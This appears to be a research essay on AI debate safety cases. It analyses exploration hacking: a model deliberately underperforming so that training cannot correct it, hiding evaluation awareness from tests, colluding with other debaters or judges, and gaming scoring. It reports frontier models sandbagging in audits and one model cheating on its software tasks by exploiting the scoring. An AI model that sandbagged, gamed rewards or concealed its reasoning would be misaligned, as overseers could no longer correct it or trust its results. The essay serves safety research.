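A developer could easily overlook this kind of failure. If a debater reaches 80% accuracy on most subjects but only 40% on a topic that makes up 14% of the questions, its overall accuracy is about 74%. The developer might conclude that training had finished with a slightly disappointing result. An exploitability test could also miss the problem, because an opponent made from the same model and retrained on the usual mix of questions may improve everywhere except on the affected topic.

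### Five stages of correction

To explain why the health questions lagged, the researchers developed a more general account of how reinforcement learning removes an unwanted behaviour. In *A Conceptual Framework for Reasoning about Exploration Hacking*, Brown, Kirch and colleagues divide the process into five stages, and the behaviour can survive if any one of them fails.

1. **Opportunity.** Training has to include situations in which the behaviour would occur. If a debater holds back only on contract law, and no training debate is about contract law, nothing corrects it.
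2. **Failed execution.** The model has to depart from the behaviour now and then. It might raise an objection that it would normally withhold, or withhold it so clumsily that the judge notices.
3. **Reward change.** The departure has to affect the reward. If the judge cannot recognise a good objection, raising one earns nothing extra.
4. **Update.** The training algorithm has to turn the difference in reward into a change in the model. Some common algorithms compare several attempts at the same question, and they learn nothing if every attempt gets the same score.
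5. **Generalisation.** The change has to carry over to questions beyond the ones that produced it.

In the critic experiment, a weak judge interfered with the reward change. To keep the update stage from failing too, the researchers chose an algorithm that still learns something when every attempt at a question is wrong. Recovery under a perfect judge was slow even though this choice made correction easier.

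In the self-play experiment, the researchers ruled out the stages one at a time until only generalisation was left. The training questions included health, so the debaters had opportunities to hold back. Transcripts showed frequent failures of execution, and a statistical analysis linked those failures to lower rewards. The debaters also followed the instruction less and less as training went on, so the updates were having some effect. The researchers acknowledge that ruling out these stages took a long time, even though they had designed the behaviour and knew which topic it affected.

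None of the five stages requires the model to understand that it is in training. An ordinary flaw in the setup can stop training from removing a bad habit just as effectively as a deliberate strategy can. A safety case therefore has to rule out persistent underperformance even if the developer has good reason to think the model is not scheming. In deliberate exploration hacking, the model itself causes one of the stages to fail or makes an existing failure worse.

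### Why a weaker model corrects itself more

Failed execution is the stage that depends most directly on the debater's ability. A weak model that is trying to hold back may misjudge which questions to do it on, carry out its plan sloppily or reveal what it is doing. Brown and colleagues point out that each of these mistakes gives training a chance to correct the model, so less capable models generate more corrective pressure.

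Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* (2025) had already described the mechanism. If a model makes mistakes while it is underperforming, some of those mistakes will earn high rewards, and training will reinforce them. Redwood Research also identifies two conditions that make holding back easy: the model already knows which action would earn a high reward, and that action is so different from what the model does instead that random variation rarely produces it. A decisive objection in a technical debate could meet both conditions. A debater that knows about a subtle error in a proof is unlikely to mention it by accident while making vague remarks about the proof's style. More capable debaters will presumably know about more such errors.

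Small models seem to be clumsy at underperforming on purpose. Guessing on a test with four options per question gives a score of about 25%. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that scoring far below that takes more knowledge than guessing, because the test-taker has to recognise the right answers to avoid them. When told to do badly, the small models in that study tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. A model that picks answers by position will still be right some of the time, and reinforcement learning could build on those correct answers.

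Figures from the self-play experiment illustrate how much the slip rate could matter. Training ran for 256 steps of 128 debates each, or 32,768 debates. About 14% of these, or roughly 4,590, were on health. Suppose a debater holds back on all the health debates except when it slips, each slip produces one correction, and the slip rate stays constant. A slip rate of 10% would then produce about 459 corrections, and a rate of 0.1% would produce about 5. Both rates are invented because the researchers did not report one.

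In reality the slip rate would rise over time, because each correction makes the next slip more likely. The equation from Rad and colleagues can account for this. If the judge is perfect, its exact solution shows that the time needed to raise a model's slip rate from s to 50% is proportional to (1 − 2s) / √(s(1 − s)). The last column of the table compares this time with the time for a model that starts at 10%.

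| Starting slip rate | Expected slips in 4,590 debates, if the rate stays constant | Chance of no slip at all | Relative time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 459 | practically zero | 1 |
| 1% | 46 | practically zero | 3.7 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 1% | 12 |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 63% | 37 |

Because of the compounding, a slip rate 100 times lower makes recovery take only about 12 times as long. But the equation treats training as a smooth process that averages over unlimited samples, so it becomes unreliable when a run contains only a few slips. At a slip rate of 0.01%, a run will most likely contain no slips at all, and the equation implies that a model that never slips never starts to improve. A weak judge would make this worse. With c = 0.1 in the critic experiment, catching a lie earned only 0.1 points more on average than accepting it, so training would have only weakly reinforced the few slips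 that did occur.

This could seriously mislead a developer who extrapolates from weaker debaters. Suppose debate training has removed a tendency to hold back from three successive models, in about the same number of steps each time. The developer might plan for twice as many steps for the fourth model to be safe. If the fourth model slips 0.1% of the time where the others slipped 10% of the time, twice as many steps would be far too few. The reward curve would probably look flat for most of the run, as it would for a debater that could not improve further.

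The argument has weaknesses, though. Resistance to training depends on more than the slip rate. Jang and colleagues found, in a 14-billion-parameter model prepared to underperform, that the kind of underperformance affected this resistance more than how reliably the model carried it out. Slips also don't always lead training towards greater effort. If the judge penalises a debater for holding back clumsily, training may teach it to hold back more skilfully, and the developer would see fewer slips and higher rewards without any increase in effort.

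The other stages may also change with capability, and some of the changes could help. If each new debater comes with a better judge, fewer slips could produce a clearer difference in reward. A more capable model might also generalise better from each correction, although it might equally be better at distinguishing situations where it holds back from those where it doesn't. The self-play debaters slipped constantly but still recovered slowly on health, so a high slip rate does not guarantee quick correction even in a weak model.

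### Small models and imposed habits

Both experiments used small models on multiple-choice questions, so they are quite unlike the research tasks that debate is supposed to help with. Multiple-choice questions probably make correction easier, because a debater can guess the right answer but is much less likely to find the one faulty step in a long argument by chance.

The researchers imposed the habit of holding back, training it in beforehand in the critic experiment and maintaining it with instructions throughout training in the self-play experiment. The splitting disappeared completely when they removed those instructions, so it is unclear whether splitting would occur in a model that had come to hold back by itself. Such a model would first need several other abilities, such as recognising that it is in training. Its tendency to hold back could be more fragile than an explicit instruction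 or more deeply rooted. Each experiment also tested only one way of producing the habit.

Brown and colleagues also say that they do not fully understand generalisation splitting and that a better explanation of their results may emerge. They did not test any realistic countermeasures. Training on equal shares of health and other questions closed the gap, but only because they knew which topic to add, which they do not expect a developer to know. Redwood Research suggests putting arguments written by people into debates between AI systems, which would not depend on the debater making a mistake. This might work up to the quality of the human arguments, but the developer wants debaters that can do better than that.

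Neither experiment varied the size of the debater, which is the most important limitation for extrapolation. The critic had 8 billion parameters and the self-play model 30 billion, but the experiments also differed in their judges, training algorithms and prepared habits, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scale. The idea that stronger models slip less, and are therefore harder to correct, comes from reasoning about the mechanism. Testing for such a trend would require giving the same habit to several models of different sizes, training them all in the same debates, and counting how often each one slipped.

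## Whether strategic underperformance appears only above some capability level

Brown and colleagues deliberately gave their models a habit of holding back. To develop this habit on its own, a debater would have to recognise that it was in training, understand that its arguments affect how training changes it, and be willing to lose debates to influence that change. Weak models may be incapable of this. If so, rating trends, exploitability tests and training curves could all look reassuring until the first model that holds back.

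If developers could show that a model was safely below the capability threshold for strategic underperformance, they could take its debate results at face value and use it as a trusted model to check stronger ones. They would therefore want to know whether such a threshold exists and whether they would notice a model approaching it.

### Five components of exploration hacking

Jang and colleagues break exploration hacking down into five components, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

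1. **Training awareness.** The model recognises that it is in reinforcement learning and that the scores its outputs receive will change its future behaviour.
2. **Strategic reasoning propensity.** It tends to think about how its present actions affect later outcomes.
3. **Strategic reasoning capability.** It can work out a plan that serves its goals, including which actions to avoid.
4. **Strategic action propensity.** It carries out the plan coherently enough to change its measured performance.
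5. **Resistance to training.** It keeps this up throughout training and gets the outcome it planned.

Suppose a debater notices a subtle error in its opponent's proof. To hold back strategically, it must know the debate is part of its training, consider the consequences of winning, and conclude that pointing out the error would make it better at exposing such errors in future. It must then keep quiet in this debate and in nearly every similar one. In self-play, both sides would probably share this tendency to hold back. *A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking*, a post that preceded the paper by Jang and colleagues, lists as an open problem for debate that misaligned debaters might in effect collude by avoiding valid counterarguments to dangerous claims.

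Training awareness, strategic reasoning capability and resistance to training are abilities that will probably grow as models become more capable in general. The propensities to reason strategically and to act on a plan depend on what training has rewarded, and there is no obvious reason for them to rise with capability.

### An audit of frontier models

Jang and colleagues showed that models trained to resist reinforcement learning can do so, which means all five components can occur together. They then tested whether existing frontier models would deliberately underperform without that training.

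In one set of tests, the system prompt gave each model varying amounts of help. The minimal version explained only that the model was undergoing reinforcement learning and how scores would change it. The partial version added that the model controlled its own exploration and should think about the implications. The full version also supplied the strategy of underperforming on certain topics to preserve the model's values. The questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory work. In another task, models had to choose the best of four filters for harmful content while playing a character who thought safety measures were holding AI back.

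Another experiment used a neutral system prompt and put the information about training in files that the model could find and read. It ran 20 trials per condition on each of 12 models. The table gives the average share of responses that the researchers classified as exploration hacking.

| Test | Minimal information | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, information in the prompt | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
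| VCT, information in the prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Choice of filter, information in the prompt | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| VCT, information in files | 17.9% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that current frontier models can reason about exploration hacking but rarely act on that reasoning. When the files contained full information, Claude Opus 4.5, their clearest example, read them in 65% of trials and reasoned strategically about them in 45%, but deliberately underperformed in only 5%. On this reading, exploration hacking is currently limited by models' propensity to do it.

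The results from the files fit this conclusion less well than those from the prompts. Jang and colleagues describe the rates as "somewhat higher" when models discover the information themselves, but on VCT with minimal information the average rose from zero to 17.9%. Discovery may not be the whole cause, because the experiments differed in other ways. For example, the files mentioned a pass mark of 70%. A few models also account for much of the average. Claude Sonnet 4 underperformed in 80% of trials with minimal information. If every model completed all its trials, it accounted for 16 of the 43 cases of underperformance in 240 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was between 40% and 85%, depending on the condition. At least in this scenario, the propensity to act was hardly a limiting factor for these two models.

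The full-information results from the prompts are better evidence of ability than of disposition, because a model that underperforms after its prompt recommends underperforming may just be following instructions. When the researchers gave models a longer description of the character who disliked safety measures, the rate of underperformance with full information fell from 13.8% to 4.0%. They think this was because more models rejected the scenario.

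Some models were also bad at underperforming deliberately. In a published example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it would avoid reinforcing dangerous knowledge, then gave the correct answer.

The audit's definition of exploration hacking is narrower than a debate safety case needs. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the responses by their written reasoning, and counted a response as exploration hacking only if its main motive was to avoid a training update. Deliberately wrong answers motivated by concern about harm went into a separate category, and these were more common than exploration hacking when the prompt contained minimal information. But a debater that withholds a decisive argument about virology because it considers the argument dangerous is still not competing fully. The classifier could also label a model honest if it underperformed without writing down why.

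None of these tests involved actual training, where underperforming only some of the time would achieve little. Suppose a training algorithm compares eight independent attempts at each question. Even if a debater held back 80% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 4 did, 83% of the groups of eight would contain at least one genuine attempt for training to reinforce.

### How gradual changes could produce a sharp onset

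Exploration hacking could appear quite suddenly even if each of its five components grows smoothly. If a model has each component independently with probability p, it has all five with probability p⁵.

| Probability of each component | All five, if independent | All five, if they always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 90% |

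As the probability of each component triples from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of having all five increases 243-fold. A developer who watched only for the complete behaviour would see almost nothing at first and then a steep rise, much as an exact-match score can jump while the probabilities of individual tokens improve steadily. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured all five components for a series of models.

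The independence assumption matters a great deal. If the components always occurred together, the complete behaviour would grow no faster than each component, as the last column shows. In Jang and colleagues' scheme the components are not independent, because each presupposes the ones before it. Multiplying still works if each factor is the probability of a component *given* all the earlier ones, but not if the factors are separately measured rates. For Claude Opus 4.5, multiplying the separate rates of 65%, 45% and 5% gives 1.5%, but the model underperformed in 5% of trials. The right factors are 65% for reading the files, 69% for reasoning strategically after reading them, and 11% for acting after reasoning, which multiply to about 5%.

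These figures also suggest another way that underperformance could appear suddenly. If the 11% rose to 90% and nothing else changed, the model would underperform in about 40% of trials instead of 5%. A developer who monitored only awareness and reasoning would get no warning.

Smaller steps between models would make even a steep onset easier to notice. If the components are independent, a probability of 0.5 for each gives a rate of 3%, and 100 trials would have about a 96% chance of showing at least one case. At 0.3, they would have a 78% chance of showing none. A developer who went from 0.3 to 0.9 in a single generation would probably see no cases in the first model and then strategic underperformance more than half the time in the next.

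### What a clean record proves

Seeing no underperformance in testing does put an upper bound on how often the tested model is likely to underperform. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. With no cases in 300 trials, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, and with none in 3,000, below about 0.1%. Twenty trials, as in the file experiment, only rule out rates above 14%.

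A debater that rarely holds back on average may also do so often on one topic. If a debater always held back on a topic that made up 0.1% of the test questions, a developer would have about a 5% chance of running 3,000 trials without seeing it happen. The topics that matter most to a safety case could easily be this rare in a general test.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere. If the model can recognise tests, thousands of trials without underperformance only put an upper bound on how often it underperforms on inputs it classifies as tests.

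The limit on p applies only to the tested model, so it cannot by itself support a conclusion about the model's successor. Clean results from several generations would add little. Even if models were random draws from some population, three clean results out of three would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than 63% of the population underperform. Successive models are not random draws, since each is usually more capable than the last, and under the threshold argument that increase in capability is what could cause underperformance to appear. To apply a clean record to a successor, a developer needs separate evidence that the two models have similar abilities and dispositions. Measurements of the individual components might provide it.

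### Evaluation awareness across model generations

Awareness is the component with the best data. Most researchers measure evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use. This is close to training awareness, but a model may recognise a test without realising that its answers will be used to train it.

Some of the largest increases in evaluation awareness have happened during the training of a single model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the share of tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a rise in evaluation awareness from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. A capability threshold based on model size would miss these changes.

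*A Conceptual Framework for Exploration Hacking* suggests that training reinforces awareness and strategic reasoning, because models earn more reward when they work out how the scoring works. Debate could do the same, because it rewards a model for working out what its judge will accept. But such training also rewards models for using that knowledge to score higher. For example, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks by exploiting the scoring to do better. Greater awareness alone therefore need not make a model deliberately underperform.

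Anthropic's documents for newer models mostly show further increases in how often models say they are being tested. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 says this significantly more often than earlier models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Opus 4.8 also did so more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos. But Petri, an automated auditing tool, gave the opposite result for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic appeared confident was wrong. Fitting a trend to either measurement is risky if the two can disagree about the direction of change.

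Li and colleagues directly measured how well models recognise tests. They showed 746 transcripts to 12 models and asked which came from tests and which from real use. There were 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest. The Anthropic models went from 0.76 to 0.88 to 0.89, and the OpenAI models from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83. This is fairly good evidence of an upward trend, but some of the differences are small. Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each model because using a fixed set could lower a score by up to 0.08, which is more than the whole gain in the OpenAI family. The Anthropic sequence also starts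 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller type of model than Claude Opus 4.6 at the end, so its gain may partly reflect model size rather than release date.

### Evaluation awareness and model size

Studies of open models can isolate the effect of size better, but their findings conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a distinction from a model's internal activations. The probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones better in larger models, and the researchers fitted a power law that they believed could help forecast deceptive behaviour in future models.

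Chaudhary and colleagues left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the pattern, because they suspected these models had seen test data in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. He used the same 400 labelled prompts as Chaudhary and colleagues and also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test.

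| Model | Parameters | Best probe's AUROC | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61% |
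| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |

Within Qwen 2.5, the probe results rise, fall and partly recover as model size increases. Someone who had tested only the three smallest models would have expected the next one to score at least as high, but it had the lowest score in the family. In Gemma 2, both measures fall steadily with size. Manek also ran two checks for memorised test data and found no sign of it, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen. He could not rule out that the models had been trained on text about AI testing in general.

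These results seem to make a universal power law hard to defend. They do not contradict the trend in closed models, because those models differ from their predecessors in training as well as size, and training may well matter more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) provides some support for this. The study followed two Olmo models through successive stages of training and found that a probe could already separate test prompts from ordinary ones in the base models. The probe's performance improved after the models were fine-tuned on example responses, then changed little in later stages.

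Chaudhary and colleagues' probes detect whether a model contains information about being tested, but a model can have this information without using it. Rising awareness is therefore not enough by itself to forecast deception, as they hope to do, or to predict when a debater will start to deliberately underperform.

### Ability and disposition in newer models

The ability to underperform on request seems to grow with capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which models were told to hit particular scores below their normal ones on MMLU. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were better candidates for this manipulation. By contrast, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to do badly, gave one of just two options 58%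 of the time.

Evidence on dispositions is more encouraging. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but did not match recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos classes. In Jang and colleagues' audit, Opus 4.5 rarely acted on its reasoning, while the older Sonnet 4 often underperformed. Neither comparison suggests that strategic underperformance automatically increases with capability. In a presentation of their work, Jang and colleagues still predict that greater capability will make exploration hacking more likely. This is reasonable for the components of exploration hacking that are abilities, but their audit did not test for such a trend.

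As models become more aware that they are being tested, good results on alignment tests also become less informative. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model because of how often the model said it was being tested. The model's awareness prevented the evaluator from measuring its dispositions.

### When training would correct the behaviour

A model with the first four components would still have to withstand training. Shlegeris and Stastny argue in Redwood Research's analysis of strategic underperformance that whether it can depends largely on where the training data come from and what the model already knows.

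Training on good demonstrations is the most reliable remedy for strategic underperformance. A chess model trained to imitate grandmasters' moves should end up playing at grandmaster level, or as close to that level as the model can get. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably could not have played at grandmaster level before the training. However, the model may learn to stop holding back only on positions like those in the demonstrations, and human moves will not bring out strengths that depend on methods only an AI would use.

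Shlegeris and Stastny give debate as a case where developers will probably need the model's own output rather than demonstrations from people or trusted models, because the developers want better arguments than either can write.

Training a model on its own output works best when the model cannot predict which arguments would win, because it will then sometimes produce a good one by accident. The model could still obstruct training by picking one of ten plausible approaches and never trying the others, and then neither it nor its developer would learn which was best. But Shlegeris and Stastny are not too worried about models deliberately failing to develop new abilities, because it is hard for a model to avoid good actions it cannot identify.

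They are more pessimistic when the model already knows what would win. Their example is a model that has discovered an unknown security flaw in Linux and wants to keep it secret. A developer could reward it for breaking into Linux machines, but if it reliably never mentions the flaw, training has nothing to reinforce. They say they are highly uncertain how difficult underperformance will be to prevent, and they expect the difficulty to vary between tasks.

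For debate, this suggests there may be no single capability threshold. A debater that finds the error in a proof only after trying many objections would have trouble missing it on purpose. A stronger debater might see the error immediately and be able to withhold it every time. The same model could therefore resist training on questions it finds easy but not on questions at the limit of its ability. The worst questions for a developer would be easy for the debater but too hard for the judge. As models improve, more questions will probably fall into this group, even if the models' dispositions stay the same.

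### Whether a model could hide the precursors

Jang and colleagues are fairly optimistic about early warning. They think the current gap between models' ability to hold back and their propensity to do so gives developers time to build countermeasures. If the components develop at different times, developers can measure each one in weaker models and watch for the last one to start appearing.

A model that can underperform strategically could also underperform on tests of the components. It could misclassify transcripts when asked which ones are tests, keep its reasoning about training out of its written answers, and behave well whenever it suspected an audit. A low score could then mean either that the model lacks the component or that it is hiding it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes honest answers.

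Measurements can miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, and in all six a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The probe's reading for a prompt also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test.

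This is weak evidence of concealment, though, because developers should expect a gap between what a model represents and what it writes even when the model is hiding nothing. The model may have no reason to mention something it represents. An even simpler explanation is that it is bad at following the instructions, which was probably true of Llama 3.2 1B in Manek's results. The probe worked best on that model, with an AUROC of 0.873, but the model was right only 51% of the time when asked directly and gave no usable answer to 40% of the questions.

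The five components also imply a limit to the objection. A model can hide its awareness on purpose only if it is aware, reasons about the consequences of revealing that awareness, and acts on that reasoning. Tests of awareness and reasoning should therefore be fairly trustworthy, apart from ordinary measurement errors, in generations of models that don't yet have a propensity to act on their plans.

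The propensity to act on such plans is much harder to test, because a model that has it may act on it to pass the test. A model that has only recently begun to do so would probably be inconsistent and sometimes give itself away, as several did in Jang and colleagues' audit. Developers would see these signs only if they tested a model at that stage. If one generation lacks the propensity and the next can already conceal it well, tests could find no sign of it in either.

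## Which checks have to be repeated for each new model

A debater's willingness to try may change from one model to the next, so a developer cannot reuse an entire safety case for a successor. But repeating the whole case would be wasteful, because some of the evidence concerns the rules of debate and is the same for any model. The table sorts the evidence that Buhl and colleagues want by how much of it still applies to a stronger model.

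| Evidence | What carries over | What the developer has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that equilibrium play is honest | The theorem, if the rules stay the same | Whether the new model's arguments are stable, and whether the estimator has enough compute relative to the prover |
| Convergence of training | Experience of how long training takes | The new model's own training run |
| Low exploitability | Known attacks, as a minimum test | The gap, using a newly trained opponent |
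| Full effort | Techniques for detecting or preventing underperformance | Whether those techniques work on the new model |
| Judge accuracy | Knowledge of the judge's biases, if the judge is the same | Accuracy on the new model's arguments |
| Limited damage in deployment | The design of the datacentre | How few bad actions the new model would need to do serious harm |

### Proofs and their assumptions

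A proof about prover-estimator debate holds for any debaters that satisfy its assumptions. Whether debaters satisfy them depends on the arguments they make, and a stronger model will make different ones. The theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues allows each player only a tiny shortfall from its best payoff. With ε = 0.02, ρ = 4 and three levels of recursion, the permitted shortfall is about 0.00008. If a new model tackles harder questions with arguments five levels deep, the limit becomes 16 times smaller, about 0.000005. Three levels of less stable arguments, with ρ = 8, would reduce it by the same factor. Two debaters could therefore play just as close to equilibrium as their predecessors but no longer meet the theorem's conditions.

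There is some reason to expect more capable models to need more subclaims in their arguments. Buhl and colleagues point out that a model may know something through heuristics learned from many examples, and that turning this knowledge into a deductive argument might take a very large tree of subclaims. They think this could be a particular problem in AI research, where good taste is hard to defend step by step. More capable models will presumably have more knowledge of this kind. If their arguments also need more subclaims per round, the theorem's bound on the estimator's compute rises exponentially.

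The sketch has no evidence for stability yet, so there is no standard test to repeat. Prover-estimator debate provides a partial sign, because it gives no answer to an unstable question. If the share of unanswered questions rose from one model to the next, the developer would have reason to think stability was failing. The additional unanswered questions would make the system less useful, though not necessarily less safe.

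A more worrying assumption is that the judge can rule correctly on the last subclaim without seeing the others. A debater could make an invalid argument look valid by defining a term differently in different subclaims. Some debate protocols penalise this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not. A weak model may never discover the trick, so its absence from that model's debates is poor evidence that a stronger model won't use it.

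### The judge's accuracy on new arguments

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic errors, such as those caused by a bias that certain claims exploit. A more persuasive debater may trigger biases that its predecessor didn't, and accuracy measured in the predecessor's debates wouldn't reflect the resulting errors. Developers can measure the judge's accuracy again with the new model on questions with known answers, for instance in mathematics, but the results may not hold for questions whose answers nobody can check.

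In the sketch, the judge during training is a model that simulates human judgement. It might deliberately misrepresent that judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues would try to show that it cannot do this by testing its skill at deception and at instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would serve a goal. They leave open whether this argument will work for sufficiently capable judges. If a developer keeps the old judge for a new debater, the evidence about the judge still applies, but the difference in ability between judge and debater grows. Upgrading the judge reduces that difference, but the developer then has to show again that the judge cannot scheme.

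Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe a similar problem for safety cases in general. Early on, a developer can argue that a system cannot cause a catastrophe. For more capable systems, the developer has to rely on control measures, and eventually on the system's trustworthiness. A developer might likewise vouch for weak debaters because they cannot hold back strategically. Once tests show that a model has that ability, the developer can no longer make this argument, even with updated data.

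### Looking for strategies the debater never tried

Full effort is the hardest property to re-establish for each new model. Buhl and colleagues list six ideas for exploration guarantees, describing each in about a sentence, and strongly expect that developers will need new techniques for examining a model's internals.

Developers could train a separate model to predict how much more reward the debater would earn by exploring more strategies. This predictor could learn from records of earlier training runs, which show how much reward further exploration brought. If it predicted almost no further gain for the current debater, the developers would conclude that the debater had run out of better strategies. But this method also extrapolates from weaker models. A predictor trained on models that tried their best would learn what the reward curve looks like when a model has run out of better strategies,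 and a debater that was holding back might produce the same flat curve. Developers could add records from models made to hold back, but that would cover only the kinds of holding back they had thought of. The predictions will probably also get worse as the debater's arguments become less like those in the records.

Developers could instead look for the cause of a plateau inside the network. A formal heuristic explanation uses a model's internal structure to account for its behaviour, with less rigour than a proof. Such an explanation might predict whether training levelled off because the debaters reached equilibrium or because they failed to explore. This approach needs no weaker model for comparison, so in principle the evidence would not weaken as the debater improved. But every new network would need a new explanation, and larger networks will probably be harder to explain.

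Perturbation analysis also works on the debater itself. It draws on singular learning theory, which relates the structure of a network's weights to what the network has learned, and it would identify additional training data that would have an unusually large effect on reward. If a small amount of extra data would make the debater much better, the debater may have been avoiding something. Health questions were such data in the self-play experiment by Brown and colleagues, where accuracy on health barely improved without them. Their setup would be a good test of the method. However, somebody has to supply the candidate data, and for a debater far beyond human ability, the missing data might be arguments that no person or trusted model could write. The research that Buhl and colleagues cite for this technique also used small language models.

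Developers can test a technique for forcing exploration on model organisms, which are known to hold back. If it works, exploration hacking becomes a less likely explanation for a plateau in the real debater. This evidence goes out of date quickly when the organisms are small, since a technique that works on a clumsy 8-billion-parameter critic may fail on a model that holds back more skillfully. A developer can remove the difference in ability by making a copy of the new model hold back, but then has to repeat the study for each generation. The copy's habit of holding back would still be artificial. Jang and colleagues found that resistance to training depended heavily on the kind of underperformance, so a technique that works against one kind may not work against another.

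The most direct check is to train Bob further while Alice stays frozen. If Alice's reward does not fall much, Buhl and colleagues would count this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking. But this run measures only how much Bob can still improve. Alice might be withholding a strategy that would earn more against the current Bob, so the developer has to retrain her against a frozen Bob as well.

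Choosing an attacker gets harder as models improve. A copy of the new model may hold back in the same way as its opponent, and a trusted model will understand less and less of the debate.

### What a hundred samples from a trusted model establish

The remaining idea on the list is best-of-n sampling, in which a model produces n outputs and the developer keeps the best. Take a trusted model that finds a certain flaw in an argument with probability p each time it writes a critique. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n critiques contains the flaw is

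P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 100, this is 87%. Buhl and colleagues would use such figures to estimate how much a model gains from extra compute when it answers, and then use that gain to estimate a lower bound on what it should be able to find with extra training. On this reasoning, a stronger debater that has trained for long enough should raise the flaw in at least 87% of debates, without needing a hundred attempts. If it does so in only 40%, the developer has good reason to suspect it is holding back, or that something else has gone wrong in training.

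The 87% floor assumes that someone picks out a correct critique. An average batch contains two critiques that identify the flaw and 98 that don't, including some that will confidently describe nonexistent errors. Developers who planted the flaw can search for it automatically. A judge who has to choose may prefer a false critique, as happened in Arcadia's random-walk example. If the judge picked a correct critique 70% of the time when the batch had one, the floor would fall to 61%.

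The average success rate can also be misleading. If the trusted model has a 20% chance of finding each flaw in one tenth of the flaws and never finds the rest, its average success rate is still 2%. But a batch of 100 critiques would find almost exactly a tenth of the flaws, so the overall floor would be about 10%. Developers therefore have to estimate the success rate for each flaw separately.

| Chance of finding the flaw in one critique | In 100 critiques | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
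|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | practically 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the success rate drops tenfold, the developer needs about ten times as many samples to get the same floor. No number of samples will help with a flaw that the trusted model cannot understand.

The check therefore weakens as debaters improve. Suppose large batches from the trusted model reliably find 80 flaws in a set of arguments, which sets a floor of 80 flaws. If a new debater could find 85, the floor is 94% of what it could find. A much stronger successor that could find 200 could withhold 120 of them and still meet the floor, which is only 40% of what it could find. The developer could switch to a newer trusted model, but would first need the same kind of evidence that this model was not holding back.

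### Flaws that people planted

In Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a more active remedy, which is to train critics intensively to point out flaws that people have inserted or already know about. In debate, these would include flaws in the other debater's arguments and in the work under discussion. Because developers already know the flaws, they can write the critiques themselves and train the model to imitate them, instead of waiting for the model to point out the flaws on its own.

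Greenblatt acknowledges that this may not bring out superhuman critiques, which people could understand but would never have thought of. A model could keep withholding a critique if it was confident that no human could have come up with it. As models improve, planted flaws and samples from a trusted model will probably both cover less of what the models can find.

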